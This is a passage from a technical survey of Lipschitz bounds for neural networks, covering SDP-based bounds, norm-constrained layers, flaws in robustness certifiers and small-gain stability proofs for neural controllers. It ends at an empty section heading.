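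Fazlyab and colleagues tried to capture such links with a variant called LipSDP-Network, which adds multipliers for pairs of neurons. The inequality behind it is false. It requires the difference between two neurons' output changes to lie between zero and the difference between their input changes. When the inputs of two ReLU neurons move from (0, −1) to (1, 0), both inputs rise by 1, but only the first output changes. As a result, LipSDP-Network allows bounds arbitrarily close to zero for the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), even though it rises from 0 to 1 as x does. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates the theorem with a diagonal T, the valid form used above.

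The 2019 results don't fully settle how tight the valid version is on trained networks. Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds almost coincide with the true constant on networks trained for MNIST, because the bounds come close to ‖W₁W₀‖, or its equivalent for more layers, which they take as a lower bound on the constant. For the identity block, ‖W₁W₀‖ is 2 and the true constant is 1, so it isn't always a lower bound for a ReLU network. The comparison does show that LipSDP removes most of the looseness caused by mismatched directions, but it can't measure the remaining looseness caused by the slopes depending on each other.

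A LipSDP bound can be converted to other norms, but the resulting bound may be larger. If the input change is measured by its largest component, the bound is multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for an MNIST image.

### Cost and faster solvers

On a nine-core processor, Fazlyab and colleagues' solver took 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000, so the time grew much faster than the number of neurons. Using one multiplier per layer cut the 735 seconds to 473 but gave a looser bound. Convolutions make the problem worse because the method needs them written out as dense layers. A convolution that produces 16 channels on a 32-by-32 image then has 16,384 neurons, more than five times as many as the largest layer in that test.

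Depth is easier to handle, because one can split the network into short pieces, bound each separately and multiply the results. Bounding a network with 500 hidden layers and 50,000 neurons took about 12 minutes using five-layer pieces. The multiplication reintroduces the looseness of the product bound wherever two pieces meet.

Later methods exploit the structure of the large matrix, in which each layer interacts only with its neighbours. *ECLipsE* (2024) uses a new matrix decomposition to obtain two algorithms that are much faster than earlier ones, with comparable bounds. The faster one, ECLipsE-Fast, typically gives looser bounds than the other, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). That paper also describes EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an optimization over eigenvalues and keeps the same optimal bound, so the bound for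 the identity block is still 2.

### Bounds on a region

Restricting the inputs to a region can remove this error. If x stays between 1 and 3, the first neuron of the identity block always has slope 1 and the second always has slope 0. Using those slopes gives a bound of exactly 1. If x ranges from −1 to 1, both neurons can switch and the bound is again 2. In a larger network, one computes the range of each neuron's input over the region and uses it to narrow that neuron's slope limits, which fixes more of the slopes when the region is small.

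A local Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction only inside the region where the bound holds. If L is a bound on a ball of radius R around the input and M is the classification margin, the certified radius is the smaller of R and M/(√2 L). In the previous section, a global bound of 10 gave a radius of 0.057 for a margin of 0.8. For the same margin, a local bound of 2 on a ball of radius 0.2 would make M/(√2 L) about 0.28, so the certified radius would be 0.2, the whole ball. However, a local bound has to be computed again for each new input.

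Fazlyab and colleagues note that a 2018 method samples gradients near the input instead, which scales well but doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

### Penalties and rescaling

LipSDP is hard to use as a constraint during training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning* notes that the LipSDP condition is convex when the weights are fixed. During training the weights are unknown too, and the condition is no longer convex because its matrix contains products of weights and multipliers.

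The mildest alternative is a penalty in the training loss. In what they called Parseval networks, Cisse and colleagues added

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

for each weight matrix W, where the norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, meaning that all its singular values are 1. Brau and colleagues show that with a suitable step size, gradient descent on the penalty alone is a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step replaces a singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

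Training trades the penalty off against the task loss, so the singular values settle near 1 rather than exactly at 1. If the largest singular value in each of 50 layers is 1.02, their product is about 2.7. The finished network can still have a valid certificate, because its norms can be computed after training, but the penalty doesn't guarantee a bound chosen in advance.

Replacing a layer's weight matrix W with W · min(1, c/‖W‖) after every training step keeps the layer's norm from exceeding c. But the optimizer computes each step without accounting for this limit, so the rescaling may undo part of the improvement.

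Rescaling only once, at the end, leaves a classifier's certified radii unchanged but changes a controller's actions. Dividing the policy u = −0.5x by four gives u = −0.125x, which has a quarter of the Lipschitz constant but is too weak to keep the first section's pole upright.

### Layers with a norm of at most 1

The remaining methods train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for every θ. Scaling the network's input or output by a fixed factor γ then gives a network with Lipschitz bound γ.

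Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation in 2018. It sets W = θ/‖θ‖, which is simple but divides every singular value of θ by the largest one. For the two layers of the diagonal network, it gives diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1). The product bound is 1 but the true constant is 0.1, so the network is only a tenth as sensitive as the bound allows. More layers can widen this gap. Barbara and colleagues measure the gap by dividing an empirical lower bound on the constant by the proven upper bound, and report that this ratio is often very small for spectrally normalised networks.

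Orthogonal layers avoid the shrinkage by keeping all singular values at 1. The Cayley transform starts from A = θ − θᵀ, so that Aᵀ = −A, and sets

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Transposing I − A gives I + A, and all these matrices commute, so the factors in WᵀW cancel and leave I. With two inputs, A has a single free number a. When a = 0, the layer leaves its input unchanged, and when a = 1, it rotates the input by 90 degrees.

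The Cayley transform needs a matrix inverse at every training step. After training, a dense layer's weights can be stored, but a convolution still needs a Fourier transform and an inverse Fourier transform in each layer, because the method treats each spatial frequency separately. Luo and colleagues point out that the Cayley transform can't produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, which excludes every mirror reflection. A square orthogonal matrix also can't shrink any vector, so the linear part of the layer can't discard irrelevant directions in its input.

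The two networks with the best certified accuracies in the previous section enforce orthogonality in different ways. BRONet's layers use I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of θ's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. LipNeXt trains its orthogonal matrices directly instead of computing them from an unconstrained matrix such as θ. Its optimizer removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, then moves along that set. Brau and colleagues know of no way to do this for convolution kernels. LipNeXt avoids them by moving information between pixels with a fixed shift placed between two orthogonal matrices.

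Almost-orthogonal layers, or AOL, need no inverse. They divide each column of θ by a number that reflects how much the column overlaps with the others:

W = θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ.

Each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Since the matrix is also symmetric, it is positive semidefinite, which implies ‖W‖ ≤ 1. For θ = diag(10, 1), AOL gives the identity matrix, whereas spectral normalisation gave diag(1, 0.1). But the norm of W can fall below 1. For example, it is 0.87 when θ has three columns of length 1 in a plane, at angles of 60, 60 and 120 degrees to one another. Barbara and colleagues report that training tends to bring the singular values close to 1, though it is slow.

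Another approach adds a correction to the layer's own input. The convex potential layer computes

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀσ(θx + b),

where σ is the activation function. Its derivative is I − (2/‖θ‖²)θᵀJθ, where J is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of θᵀJθ lie between 0 and ‖θ‖², so those of the derivative lie between −1 and 1. With one neuron and θ = 1, this is the layer x − 2 ReLU(x) that outputs −|x|. The bound holds for the whole layer, activation included, but the output must have the same size as the input.

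### The Sandwich layer

The layers built from linear maps with norm at most 1 share a limitation, because they make the product bound safe by forbidding any linear map with a larger norm. The diagonal network divided by 10 has a true constant of 1, but its first weight matrix has norm 10, so none of them can contain it in that form. The Sandwich layer can. It computes

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

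where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. A version of the Cayley transform produces A and B together.

The proof uses the same quadratic constraint as LipSDP. Let the input change by δ and the activations by e, and write v = √2 Ψe. Multiplying each neuron's constraint by the square of its entry in Ψ and adding them up gives 2vᵀBδ ≥ ‖v‖². The output changes by Aᵀv, and because AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

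‖δ‖² − ‖Aᵀv‖² = ‖δ − Bᵀv‖² + (2vᵀBδ − ‖v‖²).

Neither term on the right is negative, so the output never changes by more than the input does. The matrix Ψ corresponds to the LipSDP multipliers, and training adjusts it along with the weights.

With A = B = I/√2 and Ψ = diag(0.1, 1), the layer's two weight matrices are diag(10, 1) and diag(0.1, 1). This layer is the diagonal network divided by 10, and its proven Lipschitz bound is 1, although the product of the weight norms is 10. The Sandwich layer does not improve the bound for the identity block, because the proof again treats the slopes as independent. Those two neurons fit in a Sandwich layer only if their combined output is halved.

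Barbara and colleagues obtain a policy with bound γ by multiplying both the input and the output of a stack of these layers by √γ. They note that the family includes every linear layer with norm at most 1, but each layer needs a larger Cayley transform. In their experiments on the video game Pong, the choice of layer affected how well policies trained under a small bound.

### Why attention has no global constant

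These constructions rely on weights that stay fixed while the input changes. In an attention layer, the output for each token (a vector that represents a piece of the input) is a weighted average of all the tokens. These averaging weights are a softmax of the dot products between tokens, so the matrix that multiplies the input depends on the input itself.

Two tokens, each a single number, are enough to show the effect. Let the tokens be a and b, and let every learned matrix equal 1. The first output is (1 − p)a + pb, where p = 1/(1 + exp(a² − ab)) is the weight on b. At a = 0, the weight is 1/2 and the derivative of the output with respect to a is 1/2 + b²/4. This derivative is 25.5 when b = 10 and 2,500.5 when b = 100, and it grows without bound as b increases.

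Brau and colleagues describe several ways to make attention Lipschitz. One replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between the transformed tokens, though the bound degrades as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity instead. It also replaces layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, because that layer's gain grows without limit as the variation within a token vanishes.

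### When the computed bound is wrong

A Lipschitz certificate also depends on the program that computes the norms. The usual method is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the result. The norm of W is the most it can stretch any vector, so every estimate is at or below the true norm. For W = diag(10, 1), starting at (1, 1) gives 7.1 and then 9.9995, but starting at (0, 1) always gives 1. Small errors compound across layers, so an underestimate of 1% in each of ten layers makes the certified radius about 10% too large.

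Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of a matrix from above. Each step replaces the current matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm. After n steps, taking the square root of the Frobenius norm n times gives an upper bound on the original matrix's spectral norm, because the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm. For the 100-by-100 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the bound is 10 before the first step, 3.16 after one step, 1.78 after two and 1.0006 after twelve.

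Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a certifier that uses Gram iteration and proved its code correct in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks such proofs. They also found that the power iteration in the reference implementation of GloRo, the training method with the extra class for uncertified inputs, handled small weights incorrectly.

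To exploit the error, they trained an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This left the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged but made the program's estimate tiny. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 MNIST test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Attacks found a misclassifying perturbation within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. An honestly trained model would not normally trigger the bug, but someone could trigger it on purpose to support a false claim that a published model is robust.

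The same implementation certified an input as robust at every radius whenever all its scores were equal, and an attacker can find such inputs by gradient descent. For extremely small weights, rounding also made it compute a Lipschitz constant of zero.

Using a verified certifier barely reduces the share of images certified. On a model trained with the GloRo method, Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier certified 95.74% of the MNIST images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. Attacks showed that the model is robust on at most 97.46% of the images at that radius. The certifier multiplies the norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. This bounds how fast the margin between two classes can change, without the factor √2. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without biases, and because it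 uses exact fractions, computing the norms of a CIFAR-10 model took hours.

The proof still assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds, usually to 32-bit floating point. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two arbitrarily close inputs, so strictly speaking the running program has no Lipschitz constant. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for inputs that the verified certifier had approved but the rounded network failed on. On normally trained models he found them only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and none among the test images at the standard radii.

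An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered model kept 98.33% accuracy and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but 24 of those certificates were false. The same method produced at least 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

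Murray addresses this by requiring a larger margin. The certifier checks that the margin exceeds Lε plus two error terms, where L bounds how fast the margin changes. One term covers rounding at the input itself, and the other covers rounding at any input within ε of it. Running the model in 64-bit arithmetic as well gives tighter values for both terms. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified in each case.

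| Data | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The CIFAR-10 model loses 27 points under worst-case rounding, while the EMNIST model, with the same architecture, loses about one. Murray attributes the difference to the inputs, since rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector and CIFAR-10 images are long vectors that the certifier checks at a small radius. With 16-bit numbers, the method certifies nothing on any model.

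Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic while tracking its rounding error, which cuts the computation for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. He checked the theorems with the Rocq proof assistant, but the certifier is a Python program that he tested but didn't formally verify. Tobler and colleagues' proof covers their program but, unlike Murray's, doesn't cover the rounding in the network.

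## The small-gain condition for a neural controller

A Lipschitz bound limits how strongly a policy reacts to the state. Proving closed-loop stability also requires a limit on how strongly the plant reacts to the policy. The small-gain condition is that the product of these two limits is less than one. When it holds, a disturbance shrinks each time it travels around the loop, so it dies out.

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, set out to derive stability conditions without assuming that the system is linear or time-invariant. The small-gain theorem therefore applies unchanged to neural networks. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, trace this kind of analysis to the electronic feedback amplifier that H. S. Black developed in 1927, and credit the nonlinear theory mainly to Zames, Sandberg and Popov.

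### The theorem and its proof

Connect two systems in a loop, so that the input of each is the output of the other plus an outside disturbance. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be their gains, e₁ and e₂ their inputs, and d₁ and d₂ the disturbances. Write ‖e‖ for the energy of a signal up to some time T. Then

‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖e₂‖ and ‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖d₂‖ + γ₁‖e₁‖.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

(1 − γ₁γ₂) ‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖d₂‖.

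If γ₁γ₂ is less than one, dividing by 1 − γ₁γ₂ gives a bound on ‖e₁‖ that doesn't depend on T, so the energy over all time is finite. The same argument bounds e₂. The proof has to start from a finite T because the energy over all time might be infinite, which would make the subtraction undefined.

Now let one of the systems be a policy π with Lipschitz bound L and π(0) = 0. The bound, applied to the pair x and 0, gives ‖π(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖ at every time step. Squaring and adding over time shows that the policy's gain is at most L. If the plant's gain is γ, the closed loop has finite gain whenever

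Lγ < 1.

If the plant is linear and stable on its own, the state also converges. The state x is the sum of the free response f, which is what the plant would do with no control, and the response to the policy's actions. So ‖x‖ ≤ ‖f‖ + γL‖x‖, which gives ‖x‖ ≤ ‖f‖/(1 − Lγ). Because the plant is stable, f has finite energy, and so does x. This energy is a sum of squares, which can be finite only if its terms go to zero, so the state converges to the equilibrium from every starting point.

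The plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) has gain 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the condition certifies every policy with L below 0.5. This is equivalent to the scalar test |a| + |b|L < 1 from the first section. No larger bound would be valid, because the policy u = 0.5x keeps the state constant. But a linear policy u = kx stabilises this plant whenever k is between −1.5 and 0.5, and the condition certifies only those with k between −0.5 and 0.5.

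The condition is hard to improve if the policy can be any system with a given gain. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* derives conditions from a modified version of the theorem and proves them necessary and sufficient for stability under time-varying nonlinear perturbations. A trained policy is one fixed function, so a loop can fail the condition and still be stable. But a loop that meets the condition stays stable with a delay of any length between plant and policy, because delaying a signal doesn't change its energy.

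### Why an unstable plant cannot pass

The theorem requires a plant with finite gain, so the plant must be stable without any control. The plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) is unstable, because a single input of size 1 produces the states 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, an output with infinite energy.

No theorem can certify closed-loop stability for an unstable plant from a Lipschitz bound on the policy alone, no matter how small or tight the bound is. A policy that always outputs zero satisfies every Lipschitz bound, so a theorem that certified every policy with bound L would also certify the plant with no control at all, which is unstable.

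Writing the condition as a linear matrix inequality still limits it to plants that are stable without the controller. For a plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), the version in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* requires a positive definite matrix P for which AᵀPA − P + I is negative definite. xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function showing that the plant is stable with zero input.

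An unstable plant sets a minimum for the policy's sensitivity. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear model of a half-metre, 0.15 kg pendulum balanced upright. Without control, its lean soon grows by 38% every tenth of a second. A linear policy can hold it up only if the torque rises by more than 0.735 newton-metres per radian of lean, which is how fast gravity's torque rises. The policy's Lipschitz constant must therefore exceed 0.735, so a smaller bound would rule out every linear policy that works.

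The small-gain condition also fails for plants that merely drift. If x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), a single nonzero input shifts the state permanently, so the output has infinite energy and the plant has no finite gain. A vehicle's position behaves this way.

The small-gain condition can certify a policy for a slow plant with one state, but that policy can at best roughly double the speed at which the plant settles. If a = 0.9 and b = 1, the plant's gain is 10 and L must be below 0.1, so the closed loop multiplies the state by a factor between 0.8 and 1 at each step. A deviation takes 6.6 steps to halve with no control and 3.1 steps with the strongest certified policy. If a = 0.99, these times are 69 and 34 steps.

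### The other premises

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a controller's output can change when its input changes, but it doesn't determine the output at the equilibrium. The constant policy u = 1 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, yet it moves the plant with a = 0.5 to x = 2. Adding 1 to the policy u = 0.3x makes the loop settle at 5 instead of 0.

The loop still settles in these examples because the small-gain argument also applies to the difference between two trajectories. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* takes this approach because nonzero biases in a network can shift the equilibrium or remove it. For a stable linear plant and a policy with Lγ < 1, an equilibrium always exists. Holding an action constant until the plant settles, then feeding the resulting state to the policy, produces a new action. This process shrinks the distance between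 any two actions, so repeating it leads to a single fixed point, which is the equilibrium. The paper also covers loops with uncertain components and gives a counterexample in which the distance between trajectories goes to zero but the trajectories need not converge to a point.

Subtracting π(0) from the policy restores the premise and leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged. Takase and colleagues set all the biases to zero instead. With tanh neurons this forces π(−x) = −π(x), an unnecessary restriction if the task isn't symmetric.

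The loop must also be well posed, meaning that its equations have exactly one solution for every disturbance. Teel and colleagues give the example of a loop of two systems that each copy their input to their output, where the equations have no solution unless the two disturbances add up to zero. The gain product of that loop is 1, but a loop with a smaller product can also fail. Suppose the plant instantly outputs half its input, and the policy π outputs v if its input v is below 1 and −v otherwise. The gains are 0.5 and 1. If a disturbance of 1 enters at the policy's input, v must equal 1 + π(v)/2. The policy's first rule gives v = 2, which isn't below 1, and the second gives v = 2/3, which is below 1, so no v satisfies the equation.

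This policy jumps at v = 1, so it has no Lipschitz constant. For a policy with Lipschitz constant 1, 1 + π(v)/2 changes at most half as fast as v, so exactly one v solves v = 1 + π(v)/2. A Lipschitz bound L therefore makes such a loop well posed if Lγ < 1. In a sampled loop where the plant responds one step later, there is no such equation to solve.

The last premise is that an upper bound on the plant's gain is known. For a stable linear plant with one input and one output, Teel and colleagues give the gain as the largest factor by which the plant amplifies a sine wave of any frequency. A computer can calculate this from a model. Experiments on the real plant give only a lower bound on the gain, but a certificate needs an upper bound. If the plant is nonlinear, the gain of its linear approximation is unreliable for large deviations.

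### What the condition cost on an aircraft model

Takase and colleagues tested the condition on a linear model of a small-scale NASA transport aircraft. The policy moves the elevator in response to the pitch rate, the pitch angle and two velocities. The model's gain is 30.8, so the policy's gain must be below 0.0325. They trained a network with three weight matrices and used spectral normalisation to give each a norm of 0.31. The product of the three norms is 0.0298, and multiplying it by 30.8 gives 0.92, which is below one.

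This controller is very weak. If the pitch angle alone is off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the policy can move the elevator by at most 0.17 degrees. Takase and colleagues call the performance insufficient, but show it only in graphs and give no number. An unconstrained policy trained with the same algorithm, PPO, has weight norms whose product is 217, about 6,700 times the limit. The product overstates the true Lipschitz constant by an unknown factor, but probably not by that much.

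The theorem is probably not the only reason for the poor performance. Spectral normalisation often produces networks much less sensitive than their bound allows, as Barbara and colleagues found, so this policy's sensitivity may have been below even the already low limit. The limit also depends on the choice of units, because the state combines metres per second with radians and the Euclidean norm weights one of each equally. Rescaling the components changes both gains and might have given a less severe limit.

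The certificate also leaves little room for error in the model. If the aircraft's true gain were 10% higher, the product would be 1.01 and the proof would no longer apply.

### A local test after training

Takase and colleagues instead normalise only the hidden layers, train the policy, and then test the closed loop with an LMI developed by Yin, Seiler and Arcak. If the test succeeds, it proves stability near the equilibrium and gives an ellipsoid inside the region of attraction. The LMI contains the plant's matrices and the network's weights, so it can certify a loop whose plant is unstable on its own.

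The normalisation helps because the LMI replaces each tanh neuron with a range of possible slopes. If the neuron's input stays between −0.5 and 0.5, its output is between 0.92 and 1 times the input. If the input can reach ±2, the lower figure drops to 0.48, and the LMI must hold for many more functions. Small hidden weights keep the neurons' inputs small over a larger set of states. For example, halving the first layer's weights doubles the size of the region where the neuron inputs stay within a given range.

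On the pendulum, the normalised policies performed about as well as the ordinary one and the LMI certified a larger region. The weight norms show where the benefit comes from:

| Norm of each hidden layer | Norm of the output layer | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.84 | 1.71 |
| 1.0 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 2.53 |
| not normalised (3.42 and 4.20) | 1.17 | 16.8 |

When the hidden layers had smaller weights, training made the output layer's weights larger, so the products for the three normalised networks are similar. The network with hidden norms of 0.5 still has the largest certified region. Keeping the neurons nearly linear seems to matter more here than reducing the policy's overall gain. On the aircraft, the locally certified policy has a product of 24, about 740 times the small-gain limit, and performs almost as well as the unconstrained one.

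These regions apply to the linear models. Takase and colleagues start their pendulum simulations π radians from upright, where a real pendulum hangs straight down and gravity exerts no torque. In the linear model, the gravitational torque at that angle is more than three times the maximum for a real pendulum. The plotted regions come from one of three training runs.

### Centring on a nominal controller

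A policy's Lipschitz bound can certify closed-loop stability for an unstable plant if a nominal controller stabilises the plant first. The network then learns only a correction to the nominal controller, and the small-gain condition treats the plant and nominal controller as a single system. A correction of zero satisfies any Lipschitz bound, so the bound can certify stability only if the loop is stable without the network, which the nominal controller ensures.

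Take again the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), which the policy u = −kx stabilises when k is between 0.2 and 2.2. With the nominal controller −1.2x and a learned correction v, the closed loop is

x(t+1) = v(x(t)).

The new plant only delays its input by one step, so its gain is 1. Any correction, linear or nonlinear, that is zero at zero and has a Lipschitz constant below 1 gives a stable loop. The linear corrections v = cx with c between −1 and 1 produce exactly the policies with k between 0.2 and 2.2, so the certificate covers every stabilising linear policy.

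The result depends on where the nominal controller lies in the stabilising range:

| Nominal controller | Gain of the new plant | L must be below | Certified range of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5x | 3.33 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| −1.2x | 1 | 1 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| −2x | 5 | 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

In each case the certified range extends to the nearer end of the stabilising range and the same distance in the other direction. It therefore covers the whole stabilising range only when it is centred on that range's midpoint.

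With two states, the controllers within a given Lipschitz bound of one nominal controller generally can't include every stabilising linear controller without also including unstable ones. Consider a cart with position x₁ and speed x₂, where x₁(t+1) = x₁ + x₂ and x₂(t+1) = x₂ + u. The policy u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂ stabilises it when the point (k₁, k₂) lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 4). Adding linear corrections with a Lipschitz constant of at most L to a nominal linear controller gives a disc of radius L around that controller. The largest disc that fits in the triangle has a radius of 0.66 and covers 34% of its area. So if a certificate for this plant uses only a Euclidean Lipschitz bound on the correction, that bound can't exceed 0.66, whichever linear controller is nominal.

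Control engineers use the same idea for errors in the hardware. Teel and colleagues start with a loop that a known controller stabilizes, then replace the ideal actuator with one that responds after a short lag. In suitable coordinates, the lag becomes a separate system whose gain is proportional to the length of the lag. By the small-gain theorem, the loop's gain therefore stays finite if the actuator is fast enough.

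*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains a network to imitate a nonlinear model predictive controller, which chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over predicted future states. The method uses the network's Lipschitz continuity to prove that its approximation error stays below a set limit, so the original controller's stability guarantee also applies to the network.

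In *Neural-ESO* (2026), the loop contains a network, a controller and an observer, which estimates quantities the sensors don't measure. The proof requires the controller's and the observer's own damping to exceed the coupling between them, and a smaller Lipschitz constant for the network reduces the damping needed. The paper describes lowering the constant as trading expressiveness for robustness. The proof guarantees only that the error ends up within a bounded range, which is weaker than convergence.

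### The largest admissible bound

The table above gives a different limit on L for each nominal controller. In *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, Talukder and Kumar (2021) use a policy that adds a neural network's output to a nominal linear controller Kx. The network outputs zero at the equilibrium. They search for a gain K and the largest L for which every such network with Lipschitz constant at most L keeps the closed loop stable. The plant can be nonlinear, and its parameters can vary within known limits.

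The proof uses two quadratic constraints. The first comes from bounding the network in the infinity norm, which makes each output at most L times the sum of the absolute values of the state's components. Each output can therefore be split into parts χⱼ, one per state component xⱼ, with L²xⱼ² − χⱼ² ≥ 0. The second constraint bounds the difference between the plant and a fixed linear model, using bounds on that difference's partial derivatives over a region of states. If an LMI built from both constraints has a solution P, then xᵀPx decreases along every trajectory inside a certified ellipsoid, for every allowed network and parameter value.

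The search starts with L = 0 and a region that contains only the equilibrium. At each step it enlarges both, adjusts K and then P, and checks the LMI. It stops when it finds no solution or reaches a preset number of steps. The final values are L* and the certified region.

In the paper's example, a nonlinear plant with two states, L* is 1.1. The search stopped there because its 20 steps ran out while the LMI was still solvable, so 1.1 reflects the chosen schedule and a larger bound might also work. The plant is also stable near the equilibrium without control, so the example doesn't test the method on an unstable plant.

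Talukder and Kumar then trained a network with five hidden neurons, shrinking its weights whenever its Lipschitz bound exceeded L*. The finished network has a bound of 0.82. In 40 simulations, the median utility was 4.92% better than that of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller. The two controllers differ in their linear gain as well as in the added network, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from learning.

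### The quadcopter

Gu and Kumar (2024), in *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter*, apply the method to a simulated drone with 12 states and four motors. The nominal controller is a conventional one, and thrust and torque can differ from their commanded values by 5%. The search gave L* = 1.2613. The trained network has five hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and its LipSDP bound was 3.1519. Because this exceeded L*, they multiplied the last layer's weights by 0.4, which lowered the bound to 1.2608.

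Talukder and Kumar's cruder method, which multiplies the largest absolute row sums of the weight matrices, gives a bound of 2,920. Gu and Kumar report that their bound is more than 2,400 times tighter, but dividing 2,920 by their bound of 1.2608 gives 2,316, and the two bounds use different norms. With 12 inputs, Gu and Kumar's Euclidean bound implies a bound of at most 4.37 in Talukder and Kumar's norm. If both figures describe the same network, the improvement in that norm is at least about 670-fold, which is still enough to make the bound usable.

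Scaling the last layer preserves the ratios between the four motors' corrections but shrinks every correction to 40% of its size. Gu and Kumar say that this retains the controller's functional behaviour because it doesn't alter the pattern of the actions, but a feedback loop also depends on the size of the actions. In the scalar example, the nominal controller −0.5x admits corrections with L below 0.3. Suppose that training produces the correction −0.7x, which together with the nominal controller brings the state to zero in one step. Multiplying the correction by 0.4 gives −0.28x, which meets the limit, but the state now goes from 1 to 0.42, 0.18 and 0.07, so the certified loop is noticeably slower.

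Gu and Kumar's simulations don't test the claim. They compare the nominal controller alone with the nominal controller plus the scaled network, and the second reaches its target faster. Gu and Kumar report no run with the unscaled network. Training optimised the network at full strength, so the scaled version may not be the best network within the bound.

A more serious problem is that L* contradicts the drone model Gu and Kumar print. Their nominal controller reduces the total thrust by 0.1 newtons for every metre the drone is too high. Suppose a correction increases the thrust of each motor by 0.03 newtons per metre. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.03 × √4 = 0.06, about a twentieth of L*. But the four motors together add 0.12 newtons per metre, more than the nominal controller removes, so the drone moves away from its target height and the error eventually doubles about every 12 seconds. With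 these gains, no valid L* can exceed 0.05, so either the printed gains or L* must be wrong. The trained drone may well be stable, as it was in simulation, but the published figures don't prove it.

The drone also violates the assumption that the equilibrium stays fixed when the parameters vary. If the motors constantly produce 5% more thrust than commanded, the nominal controller balances gravity only at 7 metres above the target, while the certified region extends less than 2 metres. A network that responds to height could reduce this offset, but the theorem requires it to be zero. The simulations don't reveal the problem because they draw a new random variation at every time step, so the errors largely average out.

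## Stability from bounds on the policy's partial derivatives

A Lipschitz bound limits the size of a policy's response but not its direction. A policy that pushes the state back toward the equilibrium can have the same Lipschitz constant as one that pushes it away, so the small-gain condition has to allow for the destabilizing policy. Jin and Lavaei replace the single number L with a lower and an upper limit on each partial derivative of the policy. These limits can require that an action never increases as a certain observation increases, or that it doesn't depend on that observation at all.

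The difference is large even for a plant with one state. Let the state change continuously, at the rate

dx/dt = −x + u.

This plant has a gain of 1, so the small-gain condition certifies only policies with a Lipschitz constant L below 1. But the loop is also stable under the policy u = −5x, which brings the state toward zero six times as fast as it would decay without control. Jin and Lavaei's method proves the loop stable for any policy that is zero at zero and has a slope between −5 and 0.5, even though L can be as large as 5.

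### An interval for each derivative

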